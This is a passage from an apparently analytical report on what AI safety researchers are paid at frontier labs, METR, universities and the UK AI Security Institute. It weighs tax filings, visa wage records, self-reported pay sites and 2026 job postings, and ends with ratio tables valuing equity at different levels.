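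Unlike US accounts, UK accounts give an average headcount for the year, and dividing staff costs by that number avoids the problem with Anthropic's 5,300. The result is still an employer's cost per person, and it arrives late because a private company has nine months after its financial year ends to file. The UK subsidiaries of Anthropic and OpenAI follow the same rules, but their accounts cover only local staff, who may do different work from colleagues in San Francisco.

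### Wages on US visa applications

Visa records come closer than company accounts to showing what individual researchers are paid. Many foreign professionals work in the US on H-1B visas, and their employers must file a labour condition application with the Department of Labor. The form gives the job title, occupational code, place of work and offered wage, either as a single amount or a range. The employer promises to pay at least the local going rate for the occupation and at least what it pays similar employees. The department publishes the applications in bulk every quarter.

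Business Insider collected the wages that several AI companies had stated for technical staff in the first quarter of 2025:

| Employer | Technical staff in the filings | Lowest wage ($) | Average wage ($) | Highest wage ($) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 14 | 300,000 | 387,500 | 690,000 |
| OpenAI | 29 | 200,000 | 292,115 | 530,000 |

Anthropic's average is a third higher than OpenAI's, but with only 14 people at Anthropic and 29 at OpenAI, a few senior hires could account for much of the difference. Anthropic's average seems realistic, since in August Fortune (2026) also reported base salaries of more than $400,000 there.

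These records contain no equity and usually no bonus. A visa wage might be only about a third of salary and equity combined, based on the $387,500 wage and the $830,000 average equity cost from Anthropic's accounts. The comparison is rough because the wage is for technical staff in early 2025 and the equity cost is for all staff in late 2026. Still, someone relying on visa data alone could greatly underestimate a lab researcher's total compensation.

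Both labs use the job title "member of technical staff" for a wide range of engineers and scientists, so the title doesn't distinguish someone who tests models for deception from someone who makes them run faster. The occupational code doesn't either, for the same reasons that safety researchers are hard to find in official wage statistics.

H-1B records leave out US citizens, permanent residents and foreign staff on other visas. One such visa is the O-1, for people of extraordinary ability, which requires no labour condition application. Well-known AI researchers are good candidates for it, so H-1B records may omit some of the best-paid foreign scientists at the labs.

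An approved application does not prove that anyone got the job. Most companies first have to enter new applicants in a lottery for a limited number of places. They normally file the application only for people the lottery selects, to support a petition to the immigration service. The service may then refuse the petition, or the person may turn down the offer. Some people appear more than once, because an employer generally files again to extend a visa or move someone to another city. Counting applications as employees would overstate how many people a lab had hired on these wages.

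An application can also stay valid for up to three years. Someone hired at $300,000 in 2025 could earn $400,000 by 2026 with no new filing, so older records tend to understate current pay.

Universities and nonprofits use the same form when they sponsor H-1B workers, so it is one of the few sources that record base salary similarly across these sectors. Large universities file often enough to give a reasonable sample of postdoc and research scientist wages. A nonprofit with 30 employees might sponsor one person every couple of years, and that wage could belong to its most junior engineer or its research director.

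## Pay reported by lab employees

Visa applications leave out equity, which makes up almost two-thirds of what Anthropic spends on staff. Some employees report their equity anonymously to websites that publish pay data. Unlike company accounts, these reports can show how one person's pay divides into salary, bonus and equity. But they come from volunteers, and contributors may value the same private shares at different prices.

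### How the sites collect pay

Levels.fyi is the best-known site. It started in 2017 as a side project for comparing seniority levels across technology companies, according to *Levels.fyi*, a St. Mary's University careers page. Recruiters often knew how levels compared and applicants did not, so new employees could work for weeks before learning they had been hired at too low a level.

Contributors enter their employer, job title, level, location and experience, then their base salary, bonus and yearly equity. They can submit an offer letter or a W-2 wage statement as proof, but don't have to. An offer letter usually includes the size of the equity grant. A W-2 shows no income from shares that cannot vest until the company goes public, so a W-2 alone might make a researcher at a private lab seem to be paid only in cash.

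The site also matches job levels across companies so that users can compare similar jobs. This takes judgement, because companies use the same labels differently. Amazon and Google both have an L6, for example, but people in the industry often treat Amazon's L6 as closer to Google's L5.

AI Paygrades is a smaller collection that covers only AI jobs. On 20 March 2026, the date of the copy in Longterm Wiki's *AI Paygrades*, it was still online and inviting submissions. It had 170 manually verified job offers, sorted into seven cross-company "meta-levels" from Youngling to Legendary. Median yearly pay was $326,613, and the median base salary was $160,000.

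AI Paygrades is a poor guide to what frontier labs pay now. Many of its offers look old. The site still uses the name Facebook for Meta, which changed its name in 2021, and its menu of companies includes OpenAI and DeepMind but not Anthropic. The $160,000 median is also below the lowest wage that either OpenAI or Anthropic stated on its visa applications for technical staff in early 2025.

### What the reports show for each lab

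Neither AI Paygrades nor Levels.fyi has a separate category for safety researchers, so their figures cannot show whether a lab pays them more or less than its other researchers. AI Paygrades divides jobs into scientist, engineer, manager and other, and Levels.fyi's categories are similarly broad.

The most recent dated estimate comes from Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (May 2026), which used Levels.fyi reports from OpenAI researchers at levels 4 and 5 to estimate pay at frontier labs. It put most of these researchers at around $1 million a year and described its estimates as "ballpark".

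| Source of the reports | Who is covered | Number of reports | Yearly pay ($) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Levels.fyi, via Epoch AI, May 2026 | OpenAI researchers, levels 4–5 | Not stated | About 1 million |
| Levels.fyi, via GOBankingRates, undated | OpenAI software engineers, level 5 | Not stated | 905,750 (mean) |
| AI Paygrades, copied March 2026 | AI jobs at all companies | 170 | 326,613 (median) |
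| AI Paygrades, copied March 2026 | Google research scientists, L6, Mountain View | 3 | 786,000–1,057,750 |

None of these sources gives current median pay for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Levels.fyi's figures change as people add reports, so a number quoted from it is hard to use without a date and a sample size.

Epoch AI's $1 million figure for levels 4 and 5 is less than OpenAI's average stock-based compensation alone, which Fortune (2026) put at $1.5 million per employee for 2025. Both figures could be right, because the $1.5 million is a company-wide mean and levels 4 and 5 exclude the most senior researchers. Some contributors may also have valued their equity at an old share price.

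Google DeepMind's equity is easier to value because Alphabet's shares trade publicly, but it is hard to tell which pay reports come from its employees. AI Paygrades lists DeepMind and Google separately, but since the 2023 merger with Google Brain, a report filed under "Google" could be from someone whose team is now part of the lab.

### A handful of people at senior levels

The three Google reports in the table are from people with the same job title, level and city, yet the highest total is 35% above the lowest. The person with the highest total had the lowest base salary, $200,000, but received $793,000 a year in equity. The median total is $995,000, or $890,500 without the highest report.

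GOBankingRates' *OpenAI Engineers Earn $900K Per Year* did not give the number of people behind its level 5 figure. The average base salary was $301,583 and the average equity was $604,167 a year. If everyone entered whole thousands of dollars, those averages fit a sample of 12 people or a larger multiple of 12, so the headline could easily be based on a dozen engineers.

With so few reports, one exceptional package can skew the mean. OpenAI has promised some researchers $5 million to $10 million a year, mostly in stock, according to Palazzolo's *The AI Talent Wars Heat Up; The Bankers Banking on AI Deals*.

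### Who chooses to report

A larger sample helps only if the people who report resemble those who don't. If a lab had 50 researchers earning $700,000 and 50 earning $1.3 million, their mean pay would be $1 million. If 10% of the lower-paid group and 20% of the higher-paid group reported their pay, the site would receive 15 reports with a mean of $1.1 million, which is $100,000 too high. With ten times as many researchers in each group and the same reporting rates, the site would receive 150 reports, and the mean would still be $100,000 too high.

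This error could make reported pay at real labs either too high or too low. People with impressive offers may enjoy reporting them, but someone with an unusually large grant may worry that colleagues will recognise it. People who suspect they are underpaid also have a reason to use the sites.

Offers collected by negotiation firms come from an even more selective group. Rora, which helps AI researchers negotiate, published a table of offers in 2023, drawn mostly from its own clients. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies with the highest initial offers in the table. IBM Research raised one offer from $262,000 to $377,000, so the same candidate could have reported either amount, depending on when they reported it.

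*LinkedIn Salary* (2017) describes how LinkedIn tried to reduce self-selection in its pay data. The company grouped similar members and emailed a random subset of each group to ask for their pay, offering access to the combined results in return. Random selection keeps the invitations from favouring particular people, but members still decide whether to answer.

People may also report their own pay inaccurately. *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023) compared the salaries that some professors at 89 institutions reported in a survey with public records and found a correlation of about 0.75. Some mismatches may have come from the records, which could cover a different year or only part of a person's pay, or from the survey, which made professors choose from preset amounts. The result suggests that most answers were roughly right, but the correlation would not reveal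 a shared bias, such as everyone overstating their salary by 20%.

### The same grant at two prices

For a private lab, the price used for equity can matter more than any of these problems. OpenAI raised money in February 2026 at about $694 a share, 181% more than in its March 2025 round, according to the venture capital firm Hustle Fund. The earlier price was therefore about $247. Suppose a researcher joined between the two rounds with a base salary of $300,000 and 4,000 shares that vest evenly over four years:

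| Invented example, US dollars a year | Reported before the 2026 round | Reported after it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base salary | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 1,000 shares | 247,000 | 694,000 |
| **Total** | **547,000** | **994,000** |

The pay in the second report is 82% higher, although the contract is the same. If a site received the first report in 2025 and the second in 2026, its data would appear to show a large raise.

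Valuing shares at their price on the grant date can make unequal pay look equal. If OpenAI gave one researcher $1 million in shares at $247 each and another $1 million at $694, both would report $250,000 a year over four years. But the first would have about 4,050 shares and the second about 1,440. At $694 a share, the first researcher's grant would be worth $2.8 million, or about $700,000 a year.

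A lab's shares can also have several prices at once. OpenAI shares were selling indirectly for about $714 when the price in the latest funding round was $694, a difference of only 3%. Fortune (2025) noted that the valuation in an employee share sale, such as the $500 billion in OpenAI's 2025 sale, is separate from the valuation in a funding round.

Older pay reports from OpenAI employees may describe a different kind of equity. Employees used to receive profit participation units, which gave them a share of future profits up to a cap. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured on 28 October 2025, and the National Law Review warned that the old units and the company's newer stock units need to be valued differently. Averaging reports from before and after that date mixes the two kinds of equity.

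At Anthropic, pay reports go out of date even faster. By October 2026, prospective investors valued the company at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, according to a Reuters report relayed in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO去年收入1800万美元* (2026). That was about ten times its valuation in September 2025, so an equity figure reported that month would now be far too low. To correct it, an analyst would need the grant date, the number of shares and, for options, the price the employee has to pay.

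### Surveys within the safety field

A survey of safety researchers could avoid the problem of broad job categories, but no training programme, career adviser or employer appears to have published a good survey of their pay. Existing surveys are mostly about careers.

MATS, the training programme for safety researchers, surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. It asked where they worked, whether they had received funding and what they had published, but not what they earned. *Where do MATS alumni go?* notes that participation was voluntary and that the responses skew heavily towards engaged and successful alumni, so any salary figures would probably have overstated typical pay.

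An earlier MATS survey had 72 responses and a response rate of 46%, according to Longterm Wiki. It covered cohorts up to summer 2023, when MATS paid a stipend of $4,800 a month. 30% of the alumni surveyed said they would have joined without a stipend. This is evidence of how much they valued the training, but it doesn't show what pay they would accept from an employer.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* avoids low response rates by using public profiles. Its author manually reviewed more than 600 profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships. Profiles rarely mention salaries, so this method can show who joined labs and nonprofits but not what they earn there.

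Employers can also buy pay data. Kidd, who collected the nonprofit tax filings, wrote that MATS had used Payfactors, a commercial pay database, in its salary review. Such databases can be more systematic than volunteers' reports because employers supply much of the data, but they are mainly available to paying customers. They also can't give a useful figure for a category that includes too few safety researchers.

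### Salary pages with no sample

Some websites list salaries for an "AI safety researcher", often for dozens of cities. Orbyt, a job-search company, lists a median of $253,000 in San Francisco as of April 2026, with half of salaries between $188,000 and $330,000. It lists figures for 81 cities, including $155,000 in Wichita, Kansas. The page does not show how many safety researchers each figure is based on.

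The San Francisco median comes from a formula. Orbyt gives a national median of $187,407 and a local cost of living 35% above average:

**$187,407 × 1.35 ≈ $253,000**

The ranges also look calculated. In all ten cities that Orbyt compares, the 25th percentile is about 74% of the median and the 75th percentile is about 130%. Real samples from San Jose, Honolulu and Princeton would not have such similar spreads. The San Francisco median also rises by 10% every year from 2022 to 2026, and Orbyt confirms on its methodology page that it models the figures for past years.

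Orbyt discloses that it starts with official wages for the nearest occupation, then multiplies them by factors for seniority and industry. For very new jobs, including "AI Safety Engineer", it has fewer than 25 direct data points and tells readers to treat the result as "an expected band, not a measured one". But that warning is on the methodology page, so someone who searches for a salary may see only the $253,000 figure.

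Readers cannot use these pages to confirm other sources either. Orbyt's inputs include official wage statistics, visa applications and job postings, so agreement with any of those may only mean that the same data was counted twice.

The compensation section of Zero G Talent's *Software Engineer at Anthropic* uses 69 job postings and "0 engineers reported", so it shows advertised pay rather than pay reported by employees. Built In's *Anthropic Compensation & Benefits* (2026) summarises chatbots' answers to questions about the company, so readers cannot trace its claims to an employee or a document.

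*Anthropic Salary* (2026), on the website Salary.com, gives Anthropic's average pay as $123,211 a year. That is less than half the lowest wage on the company's 2025 visa applications for technical staff. It is also close to Anthropic's average monthly spending per employee, including equity, which Hale put at more than $100,000.

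## Pay ranges in job postings

Job advertisements usually make clear what the work is, while pay websites group safety researchers with other researchers. Labs and nonprofits both publish advertisements, which are more current than tax filings or accounts. Most US advertisements include a posted range, the minimum and maximum pay for the job, which normally covers base salary only.

### Why employers publish ranges

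No federal law makes private US employers advertise pay, but a growing number of states require it. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and METR have their main offices, has required a pay range in job advertisements since January 2023. The law covers employers with at least 15 staff, including nonprofits. METR, with 35 people in August 2026, was above that threshold, but an organisation with a handful of employees, like Redwood Research in 2024, would be exempt. New York State's rule took effect in September 2023 and covers employers with four or more staff. Colorado and Washington already had similar laws, and Illinois, Minnesota, New Jersey and Massachusetts were among the states that followed in 2025.

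These laws mainly cover salaries and hourly wages. California employers don't have to mention bonuses or equity in a job posting. Colorado and Washington require a general description of other pay, but not its value. This is why OpenAI can write "Offers Equity" without giving an amount.

In January 2026, California tightened its definition of the pay range, which must now be a good-faith estimate of what the employer expects to pay "upon hire". It should not include what a recruit might earn after several years. The same law counts shares and bonuses as wages in equal-pay claims, but not in its rule on job postings. The new definition made no visible difference at METR, which advertised research jobs at $250,000 to $450,000 in both December 2025 and March 2026.

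EU countries had until June 2026 to introduce a comparable rule. The EU rule lets employers tell applicants the range before the interview instead of in the job posting, so it may produce fewer public pay figures than the US laws.

### Safety research at OpenAI

For much of 2026, OpenAI advertised safety research jobs at $295,000 to $445,000 a year, including *Researcher, Loss of Control* (2026) in March, *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* in June and *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* in August. From August, it also advertised some safety jobs at $380,000 to $500,000.

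OpenAI advertised one job at both rates. The researcher would join the Preparedness team, which works on the most severe risks from OpenAI's models, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. An earlier version of the posting, *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, gave a range of $295,000 to $445,000. In mid-October, the range was $380,000 to $500,000, an increase of 29% in the minimum and 12% in the maximum.

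The October advertisement covers both San Francisco and London but has a single range, in dollars. OpenAI says base pay may vary with location, so the range is a poor guide to what the company would offer a researcher in London.

### Safety against other research

Job postings also show roughly whether safety researchers earn less than colleagues who make the models more capable. The closest match to the Preparedness job is OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, on a team that is trying to automate the company's research. In August its pay range was $295,000 to $445,000, the same as for most of the safety jobs.

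The other matches are similar. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026) started lower, at $250,000, but so did the general research scientist job that OpenAI was advertising in June. The job on OpenAI's reinforcement learning and reasoning team, which trains models through trial and error, had the usual $295,000 minimum.

| OpenAI research job | Date in 2026 | Posted base salary ($) |
|---|---|---:|
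| **Safety** | | |
| Loss of control | March | 295,000–445,000 |
| Alignment oversight | May | 250,000–445,000 |
| Pretraining safety | June | 295,000–445,000 |
| Misalignment research | June | 295,000–445,000 |
| Frontier risk mitigations | August | 295,000–445,000 |
| Robustness and safety training | August | 380,000–500,000 |
| Agent safety | September | 380,000–500,000 |
| Recursive self-improvement safety | October | 380,000–500,000 |
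| **Other research** | | |
| Reinforcement learning and reasoning | May | 295,000–445,000 |
| Research scientist (general) | June | 250,000–445,000 |
| Automating research | August | 295,000–445,000 |
| ChatGPT agent | Not known | 295,000–530,000 |

Up to August, the safety and non-safety ranges were almost identical. The later safety jobs pay more. The midpoint for the October Preparedness job is 19% higher than for the August automation job, but this may not be a safety premium, because OpenAI could have raised its other research salaries in the two months between the postings. OpenAI seems to have raised its safety ranges in stages, since in August it offered up to $500,000 for robustness and safety training while its frontier risk job still had the old range.

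The only job with a higher maximum, $530,000, is on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent team. The posting has no date, so it's hard to know whether product research paid more at the time or whether OpenAI set this pay range at a different time from the others.

Experience in safety does not seem to explain the higher ranges. For the frontier risk job, OpenAI wanted at least two years of experience in AI safety and four in research engineering. The minimum pay for its *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* job is $85,000 higher, yet the company says applicants "don't need prior safety or alignment experience". It wants people who are good at training and testing large models. Those people could get jobs on almost any research team, which is a good reason for OpenAI to pay them about what those teams pay.

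Safety researchers and other researchers can have the same advertised pay range but different average pay. If safety researchers at a lab averaged $330,000 and other researchers $410,000, both averages would fit between $295,000 and $445,000. Equity, the larger part of pay at OpenAI, could differ even more. The advertisements show only that OpenAI did not advertise lower base salaries for safety research in 2026, and safety researchers could still have received smaller share grants.

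This evidence covers only one lab. The Anthropic and Google advertisements often cited in press reports on "AI safety" pay are for enforcement and policy jobs, so they do not show how those companies pay safety researchers compared with other researchers.

### METR's advertised pay since 2024

METR's advertised salaries have risen substantially since 2024. In May 2024, METR's hiring pages listed salaries of $158,000 to $365,000 for research scientists and $180,000 to $420,000 for research engineers. By November 2025, its *(Senior) RE/RS* job, for a senior research engineer or scientist, paid at least $257,795.

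The range was slightly lower and in rounder numbers in METR's December posting, *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, and it was the same in its March 2026 posting, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. By June, METR (2026) had raised the range to $285,548–$503,116 in its job feed. Its August posting for a job running tests on new models, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, had the same range, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

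| METR job | Date | Posted base salary ($) | Midpoint ($) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Research scientist | May 2024 | 158,000–365,000 | 261,500 |
| Research engineer | May 2024 | 180,000–420,000 | 300,000 |
| Senior research engineer or scientist | November 2025 | 257,795–450,885 | 354,340 |
| Senior research engineer or scientist | December 2025 | 250,000–450,000 | 350,000 |
| Technical staff, research | March 2026 | 250,000–450,000 | 350,000 |
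| Technical staff | June 2026 | 285,548–503,116 | 394,332 |
| Technical staff, evaluation execution | August 2026 | 286,000–503,000 | 394,500 |

The midpoint of METR's advertised pay range in June 2026 was 51% higher than that of its 2024 research scientist range and 31% higher than that of its 2024 research engineer range. By June 2026, METR had merged its researcher vacancies into one advertisement and was mainly looking for people to run evaluations and write software. The engineer job is the closer match to that work, so 31% is the fairer estimate of the rise.

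In the most recent increase, between March and June 2026, METR's minimum rose 14% and its maximum 12%. Using the March figures to compare METR with the labs in the second half of the year would put METR's midpoint about $44,000 too low.

METR has advertised even higher pay for specialists. Its late-August posting, *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, offers $402,048 to $578,583 to someone who would spend weeks at a time inside frontier labs, investigating incidents and attacking the labs' monitoring systems to find weaknesses. A month later, METR advertised the same range for a chief information security officer, so this looks like a senior pay band METR uses for several jobs. Its maximum is 15% above the $503,116 maximum for general technical staff, to the nearest dollar, which suggests that METR sets its bands by formula.

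The 2024 tax returns showed that METR is not typical of safety nonprofits. Its job postings are good evidence of what a well-funded nonprofit offers when it recruits from the same pool as the labs, but pay at smaller or poorer groups could be much lower.

### Competitive on base salary

METR's job postings mostly support the claim on its *Careers* page that its base salaries are competitive with those at the top labs. In June, its minimum for technical staff was 3% below the $295,000 minimum for most OpenAI safety jobs, and its maximum was 13% above OpenAI's $445,000. METR is in Berkeley and OpenAI is in nearby San Francisco, so the cost of living hardly affects the comparison.

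OpenAI later raised its minimum to $380,000, about $94,000 above the minimum for METR's evaluation job, although the maximums are almost equal. The highest wage on Anthropic's visa applications in early 2025, $690,000, was far above METR's ordinary range. METR can match a lab's base salary for many researchers, but perhaps not for a less experienced one at OpenAI or a very senior one at Anthropic.

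In an older advertisement, METR called its pay competitive with Bay Area technology jobs "(excluding equity)". The advertisement, a general invitation to apply, dates from January 2023 and was still in METR's job feed in June 2026.

METR can also sponsor H-1B visas outside the yearly limit, so its foreign recruits skip the lottery. Salary ranges don't show this benefit, but a researcher who has already lost the lottery could value it more than a higher salary.

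### Whether money or talent is the limit

In an undated fundraising appeal, METR wrote that it had to compete directly with frontier labs for staff, and that fundraising limited its recruitment "to some degree" because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. But in August 2026 its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but was short of people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of that interview, adds that Barnes would ideally like METR's team of 35 to be many times larger.

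The two accounts may come from different times. When METR wrote the appeal, it accepted donations from individual lab employees, with some limits. By August 2026, it took no money from frontier AI companies or their staff. An organisation short of funds would be unlikely to turn donors away, so the appeal is probably older and METR's finances have probably improved since.

Even so, "talent, not money" is hard to separate from pay, because a nonprofit can have enough money to hire at its own rates but not enough to match a lab's total compensation. METR's president told Business Insider that its salaries were close to the companies' but came without shares. If METR tried to make up the difference by paying each of its 35 staff another $830,000 a year in cash, the lower estimate of Anthropic's average equity cost in the third quarter of 2026, it would spend about $29 million more a year, roughly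 seven times what it spent on salaries in 2024.

How much that matters depends on why people turn METR down. If they mostly want the shares, a bigger budget would help. If only a few hundred people can do the work and most are happy in their current jobs, higher pay would mainly move them from one employer to another. METR's president expected more company employees to join if there were clear regulation, which suggests he did not see pay as the only obstacle.

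METR's recruiting fits either explanation. In December 2025, it offered a $21,000 bonus to anyone who referred a successful candidate for its senior research job. It also raised its pay ranges within months of that, as an employer would if pay had some effect on who applied.

### From a range to a salary

It is hard to predict a recruit's salary from a wide pay range. In May 2024, METR advertised one technical job at $209,000 to $555,000, so two people hired through that posting could have had salaries $346,000 apart. METR's ranges have since narrowed. The maximum was 2.7 times the minimum for that job, but 1.8 times for technical staff in June 2026. For OpenAI's newer safety jobs, the maximum was 1.3 times the minimum.

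Many readers, and some job boards, take the midpoint of a pay range as the expected salary. The job board Rise labelled the midpoint of the range in METR's November 2025 advertisement, $354,340, an "average salary estimate". It also mistakenly added a "K" to both ends of the range, printing $257,795 as "$257795K" and $450,885 as "$450885K".

Some evidence suggests that the midpoints of advertised ranges are higher than typical pay. The highest-paid person on METR's 2024 tax return received $274,455 in total, while the maximums in its advertisements that May ran from $365,000 to $555,000. People who joined partway through the year could have had higher annual salaries than the return shows, but the top of the range was evidently not a normal salary. At OpenAI, level 5 software engineers who reported their pay had an average base salary of about $302,000, close to the bottom of the usual 2026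 range for researchers. Those reports are undated and cover a different occupation, so they are only weak evidence that OpenAI's offers to researchers may also cluster low in the range.

Employers can also pay more than the posted maximum. METR wrote in its 2026 advertisement for technical staff that it is open to paying "much higher than this stated range" to very experienced and exceptional researchers. Such offers would mean that the range understates pay for the people a lab most wants to keep. Because the range describes pay at hiring, it can also understate the pay of existing staff who get large raises.

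OpenAI's range also excludes equity and performance bonuses, while METR's excludes little besides benefits, so comparing the two ranges understates the gap in total compensation. METR's 8% retirement match, for instance, would add at most about $40,000 to a salary of $503,116.

### Old and repeated advertisements

Advertisements can stay online long after the pay has changed. In November 2025, METR's hiring page for research scientists still showed the 2024 range, although a job board carried METR's new senior research range that month. The midpoint of the older range was 26% lower. METR's general invitation from 2023 is also out of date. It lists only disability cover, health insurance and a mental health allowance as benefits, and omits the retirement match on METR's current *Careers* page.

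Posting dates can also be misleading. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* posting is dated 10 March 2026 and has a range of $285,548 to $503,116. But the March copy of METR's research advertisement has the lower range, and in both versions METR tells previous applicants for its researcher jobs not to apply again. METR most likely edited the pay and the job description and kept the original date. If so, a dataset sorted by posting date would list the June salary under March.

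That advertisement was still open on 12 June, 94 days after METR first posted it. METR may have struggled to fill the job, but one advertisement can also cover several hires, and METR was using this one to collect all applications for researcher jobs. Long-running advertisements are overrepresented in any count made on a single day. A researcher who checks on a random day is almost seven times as likely to find an advertisement left up for 94 days as one taken down after two weeks.

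Renamed jobs can be counted twice. The job board marked the earlier copy of OpenAI's recursive self-improvement safety advertisement as a repost, and that copy's web address names the loss-of-control job. OpenAI probably changed the title of an existing vacancy, so the eight safety advertisements compared above may represent seven jobs or fewer. An average across advertisements would then count that vacancy twice but count METR's single advertisement for many researchers only once.

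### LinkedIn's 91% rise

LinkedIn has the broadest count of job advertisements. Its chief executive said at the company's Talent Connect conference that postings related to AI safety had risen 91% in twelve months, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from 1 October. The report doesn't give the number of postings, so the absolute increase is unknown.

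The category is also much wider than safety research. InternetUA describes it as running from technical researchers to analysts and policy specialists, and gives four examples of advertised pay:

| Job in InternetUA's report | Highest advertised pay ($) |
|---|---:|
| Data scientist on a safety team, OpenAI | 325,000 |
| Enforcement analyst, including child protection, Anthropic | 285,000 |
| Child and family safety policy strategist, Google | 239,000 |
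| Programme manager, integrity and compliance, Meta | 209,000 |

Only the OpenAI data scientist might count as an AI safety researcher, depending on what the team does. The four maximums average $264,500, a little over half the $500,000 maximum in OpenAI's newer safety research advertisements, so treating these jobs as safety research would greatly understate the field's pay at a frontier lab. The four figures also don't cover total compensation, because the Google job comes with shares and a bonus of up to 20% (as much as $47,800 at the top of the range).

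Postings in the whole category could have risen 91% without any growth in research jobs. If 100 of every 1,000 postings had been for technical research and that number stayed the same, the other 900 would have had to about double. Some of the increase could also come from employers adding the words "AI safety" to compliance jobs they would have advertised anyway.

LinkedIn separately counts AI forensic analysts, another fast-growing group, whose postings rose 169%. METR's cyberforensics job could belong to either group, and LinkedIn may count it in both if it sorts postings by keyword.

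## The size of the gap on a common basis

At the yearly rate of its third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $1.28 million per employee. The midpoint of the pay range in the August advertisement from METR was $394,500. Dividing one by the other gives a simple estimate of the pay gap between a frontier lab and a nonprofit:

**$1,283,000 ÷ $394,500 ≈ 3.3**

The calculation is correct, but the two figures measure different things:

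- The Anthropic figure is an average over all staff, while METR's range is for technical staff who run tests on AI models.
- Anthropic's figure is a cost to the employer, while METR's is an advertised base salary.
- Almost two-thirds of Anthropic's figure is equity, and METR gives its staff none.

The ratio also depends on the month of METR's advertisement and how Anthropic's headcount is measured. METR's March range, with a midpoint of $350,000, gives a ratio of 3.7. The August range gives the same ratio if Anthropic's costs are divided by its estimated average headcount for the quarter instead of its headcount on the last day.

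### Repairing the ratio

Equity accounts for most of the apparent gap. Without it, Anthropic's cost per employee falls to about $453,000, and the ratio drops from 3.3 to 1.1.

The next step is to replace the employer's cost with an advertised base salary for safety research. The best evidence for this is OpenAI's 2026 safety research postings, most of which fell between $295,000 and $500,000. The midpoint of that range is $397,500, almost the same as METR's, so the ratio is now 1.0.

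That comparison is fair for base salary but leaves out equity, which makes up most of what a lab pays. A company-wide average for equity would include staff who do no research, so a better figure is the roughly $604,000 a year in equity reported by OpenAI's level 5 software engineers. With rounding, $400,000 in base salary plus $600,000 in equity gives $1.0 million, which is also Epoch AI's ballpark figure for OpenAI researchers at levels 4 and 5. Both figures come from reports to Levels.fyi, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had separate sources.

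The ratio is 2.5 with equity included. METR's 8% retirement match could raise its midpoint to about $426,000 and lower the ratio to 2.3, which would make the original 3.3 about 40% too high.

The estimate would have been much further off if it had counted Anthropic's charitable donations as pay. According to Sacra, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter was 15%, excluding stock-based compensation and non-cash charitable contributions. On revenue of $16.96 billion, that is an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, compared with a reported operating loss of $567 million. If those two items explain the whole $3.1 billion difference, and stock-based compensation was $1.1 billion of it, the donations were about $2.0 billion. Counting them as pay would give $2.8 million per employee and a ratio of 7.1, although employees do not keep any of the donated money.

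### Four employers side by side

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of safety researchers' pay across labs, nonprofits, universities and government. The figures below are for a mid-career researcher, meaning someone who runs their own projects but does not lead a large group. The closest equivalents are probably an associate professor at a university and Level 5 or 6 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

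| Employer | Base salary | Base plus employer pension | Total compensation with equity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Frontier lab (OpenAI) | $295,000–500,000 | | $0.9–1.0 million |
| Nonprofit (METR) | $286,000–503,000 | $309,000–543,000 | $309,000–543,000 |
| US university, computing | $149,000–199,000 | $162,000–212,000 | $162,000–212,000 |
| AISI | £105,000–135,000 | £123,000–157,000 | £123,000–157,000 |

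The lab's pension cell is empty because no source gives its retirement contributions. The last column leaves out health insurance and other benefits for all four employers. AISI's base salary here includes the technical talent allowance.

The ranges measure different things. OpenAI's and METR's run from the lowest to the highest salary they expect to offer a recruit. The university range runs from the median nine-month salary to that salary plus three months of summer pay, so it reflects little of the variation in pay among individual professors. METR's upper pension figure assumes the full 8% match, which federal limits on retirement saving may reduce for people on high salaries.

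Both ends of the range for the lab's total come from the same website, which makes the total look more precise than it is. Adding Anthropic's average equity cost of $830,000 to a $400,000 base salary would give about $1.2 million, and using OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million instead would give $1.9 million. Both figures rely on company-wide means, so a typical mid-career researcher probably gets less than either.

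At the midpoints, and with pounds converted at the July 2026 exchange rate, the lab's base salary is about equal to METR's, 2.3 times the university's and 2.5 times AISI's. In total compensation, the lab pays 2.3 times as much as METR and 5.3 times as much as the university or AISI, which each pay about $187,000 a year. US government pay is similar to AISI's. The midpoint of the advertised range at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is about $159,000 before benefits, and AISI's cash midpoint is £120,000 ($161,000).

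### What the equity is worth

The lab figure includes $600,000 a year in equity, and the value of shares in a private company can change quickly. The next table recalculates the ratios with that equity worth nothing, half as much and twice as much, keeping everything else the same.

| | No equity | Half the value | Reported value | Double the value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lab total a year | $400,000 | $700,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,600,000 |
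| Lab ÷ METR | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Lab ÷ university | 2.1 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.6 |
| Lab ÷ AISI | 2.1 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.6 |

The lab's shares would have to lose about 96% of their value before its total pay fell to METR's. It is therefore fairly certain that a lab pays a mid-career researcher more than METR does, but much less certain how much more. The lab's base salary alone is twice what the university or AISI pays.

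OpenAI's share price almost tripled in the year to February 2026, and Anthropic's value rose even faster, so doubling is not an extreme assumption. But those gains went to people who already had shares. A new hire gets a grant at today's price, which could fall.

The half-value column is also useful when shares have kept their price, because two employees can value the same shares differently. One who cannot sell for several years, and whose salary depends on the same company, might reasonably prefer $300,000 in cash to $600,000 in shares. Another might expect the shares to keep rising and value them above their current price.

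### Pounds, euros and living costs

Currency and living costs hardly affect the comparison between OpenAI and METR, but they matter for London and Brussels.

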